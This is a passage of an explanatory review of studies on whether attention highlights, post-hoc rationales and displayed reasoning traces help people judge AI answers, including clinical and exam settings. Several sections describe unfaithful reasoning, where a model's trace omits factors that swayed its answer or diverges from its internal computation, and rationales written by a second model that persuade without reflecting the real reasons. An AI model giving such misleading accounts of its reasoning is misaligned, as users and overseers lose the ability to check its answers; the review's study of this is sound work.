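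Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared attention weights with gradient-based measures of importance, which estimate how much a prediction would change if the numbers representing a word changed slightly. The two often showed no correlation. Jain and Wallace also looked for other weights that would produce the same prediction, both by shuffling the original weights and by searching for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the output nearly unchanged. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) gives an example in which a model answers a question about where John went, and its output stays almost the same after the attention moves to a word unrelated to the question. Jain and Wallace argue that if such different highlights can accompany the same answer, none of them meaningfully explains it.

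Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied within months in *Attention is not not Explanation*, arguing that the conclusion depends on how one defines an explanation and that a fair test has to consider the whole model, not just its attention weights. In one of their tests, they gave the learned weights to a simpler network. According to the survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), that network did significantly better with the weights than without them, so the weights must contain information about which words matter for the task. Alternative weights found by an adversarial search did badly on the same test. But Wiegreffe and Pinter also found datasets on which giving every word an equal weight worked about as well as the learned weights, so attention can't explain much on those tasks.

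Defenders of attention now usually claim only that attention scores offer *an* explanation, not *the* explanation. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), which concerns a model that predicts which laws apply to a court case, repeats this argument. Its evidence is indirect. The researchers removed the sentences with the highest scores and checked whether the predictions changed.

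Experiments with single words give less support to the nurse's reading. In work described in the 2022 survey, Serrano and Smith set the highest attention weight to zero and found that the prediction often stayed the same. Words with the highest weights tended to influence the output more than words with the lowest, but on restaurant and film reviews they had to remove many words before the model's decision changed. So although a dark shade is some evidence that a word mattered, it is poor evidence that the answer would have been different without that word.

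The type of input also matters. *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020) reports research in which attention weights were not interpretable when a model read a single text, because they acted only as a gate on each word. Medical abstracts and admission notes are both single texts, so the finding may apply to them. However, much of the 2019 debate concerned recurrent networks, an older design, so it is weak evidence about current models.

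Dangal and Shakya studied this question in models that generate text. They added a fixed bonus to the scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks before the softmax step, which raised the attention on those tokens by 16–24%. Performance did not improve in GPT-2 or Llama-3.2-1B, appeared to get worse in a larger Llama model, and showed gains and losses that roughly cancelled out in a fourth model. However, inserting commas at clause boundaries did improve the models' predictions of later words. Dangal and Shakya conclude that such tokens contribute through the information the model stores at their positions rather than the amount of attention they receive, and that average attention is largely descriptive.

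This evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. The 16–24% increase raised the average attention weight on one of these tokens from about 0.011 to between 0.013 and 0.014. The researchers confirmed the increase only for tokens five positions away, although they measured performance at much longer distances. The largest model had 3.2 billion parameters, far fewer than a commercial chatbot. Extra attention to "of" might well have no effect even in a model where attention to "ibuprofen" matters a great deal.

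### What five medical experts thought of the highlights

Carvallo and colleagues studied whether practitioners find attention highlights helpful, and whether this depends on how the highlights look. They worked with Epistemonikos, a non-profit database that many physicians use to find medical research. An XLNet model trained on 399,737 articles predicted what kind of study each article reported, such as a systematic review or a randomised trial. It correctly classified about 97% of another 18,854 articles.

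Five medical experts from different specialties each labelled 200 articles. They saw the model's prediction and its stated probability next to the abstract. Depending on the condition, the attention weights appeared as background colour, as the brightness of the words, as a bar under each word, or not at all. After each article, the experts rated how helpful the highlighted words and the stated probability were on a scale from 1 to 5.

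The highlights did poorly in every form. Bars averaged between 1.57 and 1.75, depending on the type of article. Word brightness averaged between 2.03 and 2.34, and background colour between 2.09 and 2.58. The stated probability averaged above 4 for every type of article, whichever highlights appeared with it.

The experts preferred the less precise displays to the bars. People judge lengths more accurately than shades, so visualisation textbooks would recommend the bars. The whole reason for the experts' preference may be that a row of bars under every line makes an abstract harder to read. Or the weights may have been of so little use that showing them precisely had no value. The experts' workload ratings fit either explanation.

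| Display | Mental demand | Effort | Frustration | Self-rated performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 46.1 | 49.7 | 27.8 | 61.6 |
| Background colour | 37.2 | 42.4 | 30.3 | 55.3 |
| Word brightness | 49.1 | 54.3 | 43.3 | 50.6 |
| Bars | 48.5 | 56.5 | 49.4 | 59.1 |

The experts reported the least mental demand and effort with background colour, but they felt least frustrated and thought they performed best with no highlights. Carvallo and colleagues suggest that this reflects the experts' familiarity with the normal Epistemonikos page. Only five people took part, and the standard deviations of these ratings range from about 16 to 31 points, so a ten-point gap could easily reflect individual taste.

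The high ratings for the stated probability should also be interpreted cautiously. If the articles resembled those in the test set, each expert saw only about six wrong predictions in 200, so their average ratings almost entirely reflect the other 194, where the model was right and its probability could only reassure them. Carvallo and colleagues report perceived helpfulness and workload, but not the accuracy of the experts' labels under each display, which might have shown whether any display helped them catch the errors.

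### Why clinicians preferred reasons from a different model

Hou and Wang surveyed 32 clinicians in the United States, 78% of them nurses, to compare attention highlights with three other kinds of explanation. The clinicians saw predictions from UmlsBERT, a model that used notes from patients' admission to intensive care to predict whether they would die in hospital. The model was right for about 88% of test patients. Nearly 90% of those patients survived, so predicting survival for everyone would have been slightly more accurate. Clinicians would therefore have had good reason to want help spotting the model's mistakes.

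Each clinician saw one example of each explanation:

- attention highlights, in a single colour, on the top 30% of words
- highlights from LIME, a method that removes or alters words and records how the prediction changes, with one colour for words that pointed towards death and another for words that pointed towards survival
- the three most similar earlier patients whose outcome matched the prediction
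- a free-text rationale from GPT-4, with the main reasons for and against the prediction.

Of the 32 clinicians, 15 ranked the rationales first, 12 chose LIME, and none chose the attention highlights. The highlights also ranked last for reasonableness and ease of understanding. Twenty-one clinicians complained that the highlighted words had little to do with the outcome, and several objected to shading on words like "of" and "with".

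LIME's second place suggests that highlighting itself was not the problem. Fourteen clinicians said that the words LIME highlighted matched their own thinking, and its two colours showed whether each word raised or lowered the predicted risk. An attention weight has a size but no direction, so a dark shade on "intubated" would look the same in either case.

The shading on "of" and "with" may have displayed the weights accurately. Filtering out common words would probably have made the display seem more sensible to the clinicians, and so more plausible, but no more faithful. One clinician praised the attention highlights for marking "cardiac" and "received CPR" because "my brain thinks those are important too". The clinician was judging plausibility, so the comment doesn't show whether the highlights were faithful.

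The clinicians' favourite explanations, written by GPT-4, have the same problem. UmlsBERT made the predictions, and GPT-4 wrote reasons to go with them. GPT-4 received the admission note, the predicted outcome, and six other notes with their true outcomes as examples, but it had no access to UmlsBERT's internals. If UmlsBERT had predicted a death because of a stock phrase that one hospital unit puts in all its notes, GPT-4 would still have written about the ventilator and the patient's age. A nurse would have found these reasons sound and wrongly assumed that the prediction was based on them. The explanations could match UmlsBERT's actual reasons only by coincidence, yet the clinicians rated them the most reasonable.

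A rationale like this could still be useful as a second reading of the note. It gives reasons for and against the prediction, so a clinician who agrees with the prediction has something to weigh against it, and she can check each reason against the record. But she needs to know that a second model wrote the rationale, or she may treat one model's guess and another's justification as a single well-reasoned judgement.

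The survey can't show whether clinicians would have caught a bad rationale, because Hou and Wang checked the examples beforehand to exclude obviously incorrect or irrelevant material, and the clinicians rated explanations without having to accept or reject predictions. Most clinicians called the attention highlights irrelevant even after this screening, so the negative result is more convincing than the positive one.

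### Highlights on scans and laboratory results

Medical images offer a more direct way to check a highlight, because a specialist can mark where the disease is. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*, Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025) built a model that recognises a group of muscle diseases in MRI scans. It combines a network that analyses the whole image with one that analyses small patches, and an "attention gate" controls how the two merge. This mechanism differs from the token-to-token attention of a language model, but the result on screen is similar, with a saliency map that colours the regions the model supposedly relied on.

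The model classified about 95% of scans correctly, but on five scans that a senior radiologist had marked up, only about 30% of its maps' colouring fell inside the affected areas on average. The researchers also blurred each scan bit by bit, once starting with the map's highest-ranked regions and once with its lowest-ranked. If the map were faithful, starting with the highest-ranked regions should disrupt the prediction much more, but the average difference was 0.002 on a scale from −1 to 1.

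Seven radiologists, mostly residents and clinical researchers, then judged the five maps. None agreed that the maps avoided irrelevant or misleading areas. Five said they distrusted the model, and the other two tended to distrust it. The blurring test supported their doubts about the maps, but the model itself was usually right. If radiologists acted on this distrust, they would reject many correct diagnoses along with the few wrong ones. Poor highlights can therefore cause harm by making people rely on a model too little, although this study recorded only attitudes.

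*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) asked clinicians to make decisions using AICare, a system that estimates the risk of death for patients with kidney failure and the risk of premature birth in multiple pregnancies. A self-attention mechanism assigns an importance score to each measurement in the record, such as albumin or potassium. Clinicians see these scores as percentages in a list, next to a curve of the patient's risk over time and a summary written by a language model. Sixteen clinicians at three Chinese hospital sites each assessed five patients with AICare and five without it.

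With AICare, clinicians' average workload fell from 47.5 to 41.6 out of 100, and their confidence in their assessments rose from 3.29 to 3.71 out of 5. Both changes were statistically significant. Zhu and colleagues could compare accuracy only for the eight clinicians at one hospital.

| Clinicians | Correct without AICare | Correct with AICare |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 25 of 40 (62.5%) | 29 of 40 (72.5%) |
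| Five seniors | 14 of 25 (56.0%) | 20 of 25 (80.0%) |
| Three juniors | 11 of 15 (73.3%) | 9 of 15 (60.0%) |

None of these differences was significant, and the juniors' apparent decline is a difference of only two assessments. The clearest finding is that confidence rose without a demonstrable rise in accuracy. In screen recordings of 12 clinicians, the nine seniors inspected points on the risk curve over three times as often as the three juniors did. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as experts testing the system while novices relied on it, and they warn that juniors may accept its output too readily. That is plausible, but data from three juniors is weak evidence for it.

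In the interviews, two physicians treated importance scores as the system's medical reasoning. A chief physician distrusted AICare when it gave a high rank to cystatin C, a marker of kidney function, in a case where she thought this contradicted medical knowledge. Another, who normally concentrated on albumin and potassium, said that the high scores for sodium and a hormone had widened her thinking. If attention weights are as loosely tied to predictions as the earlier experiments suggest, the medical plausibility of a score is only weak evidence of whether the prediction is right. A third physician had stronger evidence of an error because she could check the written summary against the record. The summary listed a digestive disease as a risk factor, although the record showed a value of zero for it.

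The AICare study also can't isolate the effect of the importance scores. Clinicians worked either with the patient's data alone or with AICare, which gave them a prediction, a curve, the scores and a summary all at once. Any of these could have reduced their workload or raised their confidence.

### Studies that counted decisions

The two studies of highlighted medical text recorded opinions, and preference is weak evidence of usefulness. Both also used small encoder models, which classify text instead of writing it. A chatbot generates hundreds of tokens per answer, each with its own attention weights, so a designer would also have to choose which tokens' weights to show. The evidence on how highlights affect decisions comes from experiments that used highlights from sources other than attention weights.

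The study closest to practitioners' work is *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025). In it, 47 trained tutors and 48 people from an online panel judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective, for instance because it recognised effort instead of just saying "good job". GPT-4 labelled each piece of praise as effective or not, wrote a short justification and marked the passages it classed as good praise. The highlights were therefore part of GPT-4's output, not attention weights. Each participant made 20 judgements with each display, and four of every 20 labels were wrong.

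| Display | Accuracy: tutors | Accuracy: panel | Wrong labels accepted: tutors | Wrong labels accepted: panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label alone | 70.3% | 74.2% | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Label and highlights | 70.7% | 76.2% | 65.4% | 79.2% |
| Label and written reasons | 72.6% | 74.8% | 75.0% | 79.7% |
| Label, highlights and reasons | 72.9% | 76.8% | 71.8% | 83.9% |

Highlights had no significant effect on accuracy or on how often people accepted wrong labels. Written reasons did not significantly change accuracy either, but they made people accept more wrong labels, as explanations did in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. On this evidence, highlights are safer than written reasons, but tutors spent about 11 seconds on each judgement with highlights, compared with 6 seconds with the label alone, and did not catch more errors.

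The tutors' training did not help them much. They accepted fewer wrong labels than the panel, but they also overrode more correct ones and were less accurate overall. Since 80% of the labels were right, anyone who accepted them all would have been more accurate than either group.

Highlights have worked better where they made the advice easy to check. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people followed wrong advice less often when the explanation highlighted a route than when it described the route in words, in both medium and hard mazes. Shading "low dose" does not let readers check the answer this way, because nothing in the question shows whether the dose makes the combination safe.

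Using human input to select which of a model's highlights to show may also help. In the experiments in *Selective Explanations* (2023), this selection improved accuracy and reduced overreliance when texts were drawn at random. It made no significant difference on a fixed set of texts, where the trend was slightly negative, so the benefit depends on which texts people see. If the benefit holds up, it would resemble that of Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system, whose highlights helped users without being faithful. The selection might help because words that people consider relevant support a correct prediction more often than a wrong one, regardless of how the model used them.

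Without such a link to correctness, highlighting can persuade people without informing them. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) describes an earlier experiment in which highlighted words raised people's trust in a model's predictions even when the researchers had picked the words at random. Ding and colleagues found the same effect with random citations. The clinicians in Hou and Wang's survey were less easily persuaded, perhaps because they knew enough about intensive care to recognise an irrelevant word.

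Subject knowledge protects practitioners much less when the highlighted factors are sensible but the prediction is wrong. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops that the United Kingdom's medicines regulator held with clinicians, regulators and data scientists. The group examined a model that predicts heart attacks, with LIME bars showing how much each factor contributed. The model predicted a high risk for one low-risk patient with 97% confidence, the same confidence as in a case it got right. The bars highlighted the patient's age, an irregular heartbeat, kidney disease and a past stroke, all of which the experts considered clinically valid reasons.

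In a pilot study, eight other clinicians diagnosed ten synthetic patients, first alone and then with the model's prediction, its confidence and the bars. The clinicians disagreed with the model on six patients and switched to its diagnosis for five of them, which made them more accurate overall but led them to a wrong diagnosis for one. All eight said the explanations had made them more confident. Since nobody saw the predictions without the bars, it is impossible to say how much the bars contributed to these changes.

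## Does showing the model's reasoning help people judge its answers?

A reasoning trace seems to offer more than a post-hoc explanation, because the model writes it first and then uses it to produce the answer. If the nurse could read the trace, she might find where it mentions the bleeding risk and then turns to something else. But most products don't show the trace.

### What users see instead of the trace

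According to *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, no setting returns the raw reasoning trace. Developers can request a summary, which a different model writes. Recent Claude models return no reasoning text unless the developer asks for it, and some may refuse to include their internal reasoning in the answer.

Similarly, OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that the models the company hosts do not offer the raw trace, but its downloadable gpt-oss models produce one that developers can display. Developers receive summaries only if they opt in, according to documentation quoted in a reply on the company's developer forum, *Why Does Reasoning Summaries Do This?*. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) notes that ChatGPT typically puts its reasoning in a drop-down panel that users have to open.

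Depending on the product, the nurse might see no reasoning, a summary, or a summary she has to click to open. She would see a full trace mainly with open models such as DeepSeek R1.

### What a trace can leave out

Suppose the nurse mentions in her question that a colleague thinks the combination is safe. That remark might make the model more likely to answer "yes", even though its trace discusses only enzymes and doses. She couldn't discover this by reading the trace, but a researcher could by asking the question many times with and without the remark. If the remark changes the answers but never appears in the traces, the traces are leaving out something that influenced the model.

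Palod and colleagues cite several papers on such unfaithful reasoning, including Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025). The second paper concerns reasoning models, which developers train to write long traces, so that training did not eliminate the problem. Fernandes and colleagues cite other work from 2025 in which the written reasoning diverged from the model's internal computation.

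Palod and colleagues also discuss the finding that the correctness of a trace is only loosely related to the correctness of the answer that follows it. In some experiments, models reached correct answers after traces that did not need to mean anything to a human reader. A reader who spots a mistake in a trace therefore has some reason to doubt the answer, but less than if a pharmacist had made the same mistake while reasoning aloud.

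A summary of the trace can lose more information. If the trace included the sentence "both drugs raise bleeding risk, but the question is about interactions", a summary might keep the point about enzymes and omit the bleeding risk. Anthropic says that its summaries preserve the key ideas. For the nurse, the key idea is whatever should make her phone the pharmacist, and a summariser has no sure way to identify it.

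### Five displays for the same kind of answer

Unfaithful reasoning can still help readers judge answers if it looks different for right answers than for wrong ones. Palod and colleagues tested whether reasoning helps readers, using difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited high-school graduates online, who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Participants were paid $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgement.

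The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five displays. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups also saw either R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of it by GPT-4o-mini, a one-sided explanation arguing that the answer was right, or a two-sided explanation arguing for and against the answer. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote both kinds of explanation.

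| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap in points | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues found that false trust was highest with the answer alone and lower with every other display. These figures don't support their conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone. In a footnote, they acknowledge the high figure for the answer alone and attribute it to participants' limited knowledge, but they keep their conclusion. Acceptance of wrong answers did not rise with traces either (54.0%, compared with 54.2% for the answer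 alone). It rose only with one-sided explanations, by about four points.

People judged 60.4% of answers correctly with each of the two leading displays, traces and two-sided explanations, and their acceptance rate was about 21 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The paper nevertheless describes traces as persuasive but not informative, and two-sided explanations as the only display that helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Even the group that saw summaries accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the group that saw only the answer. Traces and two-sided explanations differed mainly in how willing people were to accept answers. People accepted 64.5% of all answers with traces but 57.3% with two-sided explanations, the same share as with the answer alone.

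These differences may also be due to chance. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgements, so its standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation, is roughly

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100) = 0.05, or five percentage points.

Two-sided explanations lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 7.3 points, from 52 out of 96 to 45 out of 96. The standard error for a difference between two groups is about seven points, so this drop is about one standard error, whereas researchers usually look for about two. The largest change in the table, a 14.6-point rise in acceptance of right answers with traces, is slightly more than two standard errors.

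Even that result is uncertain, because each person contributed about four judgements to each rate and the table allows many comparisons. The main text reports no significance tests. A larger study could find that traces help, that two-sided explanations help more, or that neither helps much.

### Who found the reasoning helpful

Before seeing each answer, participants said how familiar they were with the problem. Palod and colleagues report the share of correct judgements at each level of familiarity.

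| Familiarity | Answer alone | Trace | Summary | One-sided | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I know the answer immediately" | 80.0% | 63.6% | 79.2% | 76.9% | 61.5% |
| Might solve it with more time | 47.4% | 61.7% | 51.8% | 61.0% | 64.0% |
| Cannot solve it | 46.7% | 58.9% | 57.0% | 51.2% | 56.7% |

People who said they knew the answer did best without any explanation. Those who could not solve the problem did 10 to 12 points better with a trace, a summary or a two-sided explanation than with the answer alone. The first row is probably unreliable, since 61.5% suggests a sample of only 13 judgements, eight of them correct. The pattern is still plausible, because someone who already knows the answer can compare it directly with the model's, and a long argument for a different answer can distract or mislead them.

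Participants also said whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of one-sided explanations and only 56.5% of traces. A different model wrote the one-sided explanations, so they could not show how R1 had reached its answers, whereas R1's traces at least came from the same process as the answers. Participants were rating plausibility, as the clinicians did when they preferred GPT-4's reasons for another model's predictions.

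Participants accepted the answer 86.7% of the time when they called the trace helpful and 35.6% of the time when they called it unhelpful. The reported accuracy and false trust imply that about 55% of the answers with "helpful" traces were right, compared with about 44% of the rest. Participants had picked up on a real but weak sign of correctness and treated it as a strong one, since acceptance differed by 51 points and correctness by only about 11.

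### Arguments for and against the answer

An earlier study of fact-checking supports two-sided explanations. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to explain both why a claim was true and why it was false. People who saw both arguments judged claims more accurately than people who saw a one-sided explanation that was wrong, but somewhat less accurately than people who saw one that was right.

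Readers can simply adopt the conclusion of a one-sided explanation, but they have to choose between two opposing arguments. Si and colleagues found that people who judged correctly often cited a more thorough argument for the correct side or factual errors in the other. Sometimes ChatGPT reached the same verdict in both arguments, even though its instructions were to argue for opposite ones.

A two-sided explanation helps the nurse if the case against the answer includes the bleeding risk. If the model omits that risk, it may give a weak objection instead, such as a rare allergy, which will make the answer look safer. A model that always has to produce an objection will also sometimes produce a persuasive one against a correct answer.

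Palod and colleagues found the same trade-off. Two-sided explanations lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 11.1 percentage points and of right answers by 6.3, compared with one-sided explanations. If these rates held in ordinary use, two-sided explanations would make readers' judgments more accurate overall only when more than about 36% of answers were wrong. When 5% were wrong, readers would reject about 11 more right answers for every additional wrong answer they caught. Rejecting that many right answers may be acceptable for drug questions but probably not for most others.

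Showing people a source may work just as well as showing them two-sided explanations. In the fact-checking study, two-sided explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing people the passages that a search had retrieved. The nurse could also check a drug interaction in the passages, whereas she would have to trust the facts in both of the model's arguments.

### Summaries that raised trust without improving performance

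People who use a chatbot at work usually have to produce their own answer as well as judge the model's. To study this, Fernandes and colleagues had 559 people in the United States each solve ten reasoning problems in the style of the law-school admission test. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants had to consult an AI chatbot at least once per problem and could send it as many messages as they liked.

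One group saw only the chatbot's answer. A second group saw the answer and a summary of the chatbot's reasoning. The third saw the full reasoning trace first and had to press a button to reveal the answer. The researchers chose problems on which the models scored five out of ten, so someone who always copied the chatbot's answer would also score five.

| | Answer alone | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
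| Problems solved, of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Own estimate of problems solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

Summaries raised trust significantly but did not improve performance. With almost 190 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference in scores is about 0.3 of a problem, so any real benefit from summaries in this task was probably small. People also found the chatbot more interesting and exciting with either form of reasoning. This should worry designers, because a survey of users would have favoured the summaries even though the summaries did not help them solve more problems.

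The group with full traces solved fewer problems than either of the others. This result is hard to attribute to the traces alone, because Fernandes and colleagues gave that group a different model, gpt-oss-20b. The other groups used GPT-5, which does not reveal its full traces. The two models scored the same on the chosen problems, but they may have responded differently to participants' follow-up questions. Another difference was the button, which let participants continue without revealing the answer. A fair test would show the same model's answers with and without its trace, as Palod and colleagues did.

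The study also can't show whether the full-trace group accepted more of the chatbot's wrong answers, because a lower score could mean that people copied more mistakes or that they abandoned more correct answers. In their comments, 35% of this group said they used the model as their main source of answers, compared with 28% of those who saw summaries. About 10% found the traces too long or confusing, and one participant asked the chatbot to "dumb it down".

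No format helped people judge their own performance. In all three groups, people's estimates of their scores were almost unrelated to their actual scores, with correlations of 0.10 or less. People were about five to seven points out of 100 more confident in their correct answers than in their incorrect ones, and this difference did not vary significantly between groups.

Full traces seem to have left people about as confident as those who saw only answers, even though they performed worse. Fernandes and colleagues say instead that traces inflated people's confidence in their own performance. In the table, the full-trace group thought they had solved 7.91 problems, almost exactly what the answer-only group thought, but they overestimated by more because they had solved fewer. Their confidence ratings for individual answers also did not differ significantly from those of the other groups. This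 is still a bad outcome for safety, since nothing prompted people to be more careful.

### When the reader knows something the model doesn't

The nurse may not know how the liver clears each drug, but she knows that her patient had a nosebleed this morning, which the chatbot can't take into account unless she mentions it. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested whether visible reasoning makes people less likely to use such knowledge.

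In a preregistered experiment, 752 people acted as hiring managers. They studied ten past hiring decisions and then predicted the outcome for new candidates, earning 7.5 cents for each correct decision. For each candidate, they made a decision alone, saw the AI's recommendation, and then decided again. In the first 20 rounds, participants and the AI had the candidate's ratings for education and experience. In the next 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which had the most influence on the outcome. The researchers told them that the AI did not have this rating.

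Some participants saw only a message that the AI was thinking. Others saw a brief version of its reasoning, with one line of argument leading to the recommendation, or an extensive version with three.

| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, person knows more | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra information, in points | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

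People with extra information relied on the AI less in every group, as they should have. This drop was smaller when they could see its reasoning, and their accuracy improved by two to three points less. Three points is a modest loss, less than one decision in 20. It matters because participants had good reason to trust their own judgment. They had already made their own decision, they had the most important piece of information, and they knew the AI lacked it.

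However, the comparison of gains probably overstates the loss. Each gain is the accuracy in the second phase minus the accuracy in the first, and Chen, Gao and Liang report that visible reasoning modestly improved accuracy in the first phase. The gain was therefore smaller partly because people who saw the reasoning started with higher accuracy. The rise of about four points in agreement during the second phase is more direct evidence that reasoning made people more likely to agree with the AI when they had good reason not to.

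The brief and extensive versions of the reasoning had similar effects on agreement, so replacing a long trace with a short summary may save users time without making them less likely to defer to the model. The hiring task was artificial, with outcomes generated by a formula, and a nurse might be less willing to set aside what she knows about a real patient than participants were to set aside a rating on a screen. But she might defer more if the reasoning uses medical vocabulary, a possibility Chen, Gao and Liang raise about experts in general.

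### Flawed reasoning beside a right answer

In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that people were less willing to accept an AI's answer when they noticed bad reasoning. In their online study, 68 people each asked an AI six factual questions and saw its answers with step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning was correct for three questions and contained a deliberate error for the other three. It ended with a sentence expressing certainty, a sentence expressing doubt, or neither.

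People accepted 94% of answers with correct reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning. Whether the closing sentence expressed certainty or doubt had an effect of similar size. People accepted 96% of answers when the AI expressed certainty, 91% when it said nothing about certainty, and 84% when it expressed doubt. The researchers added these sentences regardless of whether the reasoning was sound, so people were responding to a cue that could not help them judge the answers.

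The lower acceptance of answers with flawed reasoning does not necessarily show good judgement. In the example that Sun and colleagues publish, the AI is asked whether Miami is on the American West Coast and correctly says no in both versions. In the flawed version, it first places Miami in California, then puts it on the Atlantic and still reaches the correct conclusion. Someone who rejected the answer because of the mistake about California would have rejected a true statement.

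If the other questions followed the same pattern, as the description of the materials suggests, the study never measured whether people reject wrong answers. The study does show that readers treat the quality of the reasoning as evidence about the answer. That is sensible in general, but it leads them to reject right answers that come with bad reasoning, and in real traces the quality of the reasoning often doesn't match the correctness of the answer. Most people probably knew where Miami is, which may explain why acceptance stayed so high.

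The study also compared three ways of revealing the reasoning. Acceptance was 89% when the reasoning appeared with the answer, 95% when it appeared after a short delay, and 88% when it appeared at the press of a button. Sun and colleagues found no significant effect of format, but with 22 or 23 people in each group, they could have missed a moderate one. The result is therefore weak evidence about drop-down panels like the one in ChatGPT.

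Participants said they used the reasoning to check the AI's logic, and many asked for separate steps so they could see where it went wrong. Whether readers can find a faulty step is a separate question from whether they accept the answer.

### Why the results seem to disagree

The studies agree fairly well that displaying the model's reasoning tends to make people trust it or agree with it more, although summaries had little effect on acceptance in the experiment by Palod and colleagues. The studies differ on whether this leads to better decisions, and a small calculation shows why it need not.

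Suppose that visible reasoning persuades people to adopt the model's answer in some cases where they would otherwise have given a different one. Let *s* be these cases as a share of all decisions, *p* the share of them in which the model is right, and *q* the share in which the person's original answer was right. Then

change in accuracy = *s* × (*p* − *q*).

If people switch to the model's answer in 10% of all decisions, and in those cases the model is right 60% of the time and they were right 30% of the time, their accuracy rises by three points. If the two percentages are reversed, it falls by three points. Persuasion therefore helps people who are less accurate than the model and harms people who are more accurate, even if the reasoning doesn't help either group tell good answers from bad.

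The hiring experiment fits this closely. By design, the AI was more accurate than people when both had the same information, and less accurate when people had the extra rating. Visible reasoning made people agree with the AI more in both cases, which helped when the AI was more accurate and hurt when it was less accurate. The exam results seem to fit too, though the groups were small. With a trace, people who couldn't solve a problem judged answers better, while people who said they knew the answer judged them worse.

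Fernandes and colleagues used law-school problems that contained all the information needed to answer them. People who saw only the chatbot's answer already did better than the chatbot, so they had little to gain from agreeing with it more. Summaries raised people's trust but didn't change their scores.

A small experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) had a similar result. Its 27 participants solved visual puzzles by inferring a missing panel. Seeing the AI's prediction improved their accuracy. Adding an explanation afterwards, either a heatmap or a written rationale, raised their confidence but not their accuracy.

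The studies also measured different outcomes. Palod and colleagues asked people to accept or reject an answer, Fernandes and colleagues counted problems solved, Chen, Gao and Liang measured agreement and accuracy, and Sun and colleagues measured acceptance of answers that were apparently all correct. Only the study by Palod and colleagues directly measured how often people accept wrong answers with each display, and it was too small to rank the displays.

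None of the four studies recruited practitioners to make decisions in their own field. The nurse resembles participants in two of them, because she knows less than the model about pharmacology and more about her patient. Visible reasoning could help her judge the pharmacology in an answer but also lead her to make poorer use of what she knows about the patient. A display could list the patient facts the model used, so that she would notice the nosebleed was missing. The hiring experiment suggests that this may not be enough, since its participants knew exactly what the AI was missing.

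Fernandes and colleagues recommend that interfaces ask users for their own reasoning before showing the model's, but they did not test this. The hiring experiment partly tests it, and the result is discouraging. Participants had to decide before they saw the AI's recommendation, and seeing its reasoning still moved them towards that recommendation. However, they only had to choose between hiring and not hiring. People who write down a reason, such as "nosebleed this morning, on a blood thinner", might find it harder to set aside.

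## Can readers find the faulty step in displayed reasoning?

Someone can reject a wrong answer because it surprises them, without noticing the mistake in the reasoning. Researchers therefore plant mistakes in the reasoning to test how well people read it.

### Planting a known error

Researchers start with a chain of reasoning that they have checked and found sound. They change one step, confirm that the change introduced only the intended error, and show some readers the faulty chain and others the sound one. Readers then say whether the reasoning contains an error and, in some studies, which step it is in. Errors that models make on their own would be more realistic, but a chain may contain several, and experts can disagree about where the reasoning first went wrong.

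Sound chains of reasoning matter as much as faulty ones, because a reader who reports an error every time will flag every chain with a planted error. Researchers therefore have to compare the share of faulty chains that readers flag with the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound chains they flag.

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 125 students each judged ten solutions to school mathematics problems, nine with a planted error and one without. Students judged between 73.5% and 85.6% of the solutions correctly, depending on the layout. These scores can mislead because the mix was so uneven that someone who called every solution wrong without reading it would have scored 90%. Zhou and colleagues also asked which step was wrong, which is a better test because the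 solutions had four to seven steps and a guess would usually miss.

### Omissions, contradictions and invented details

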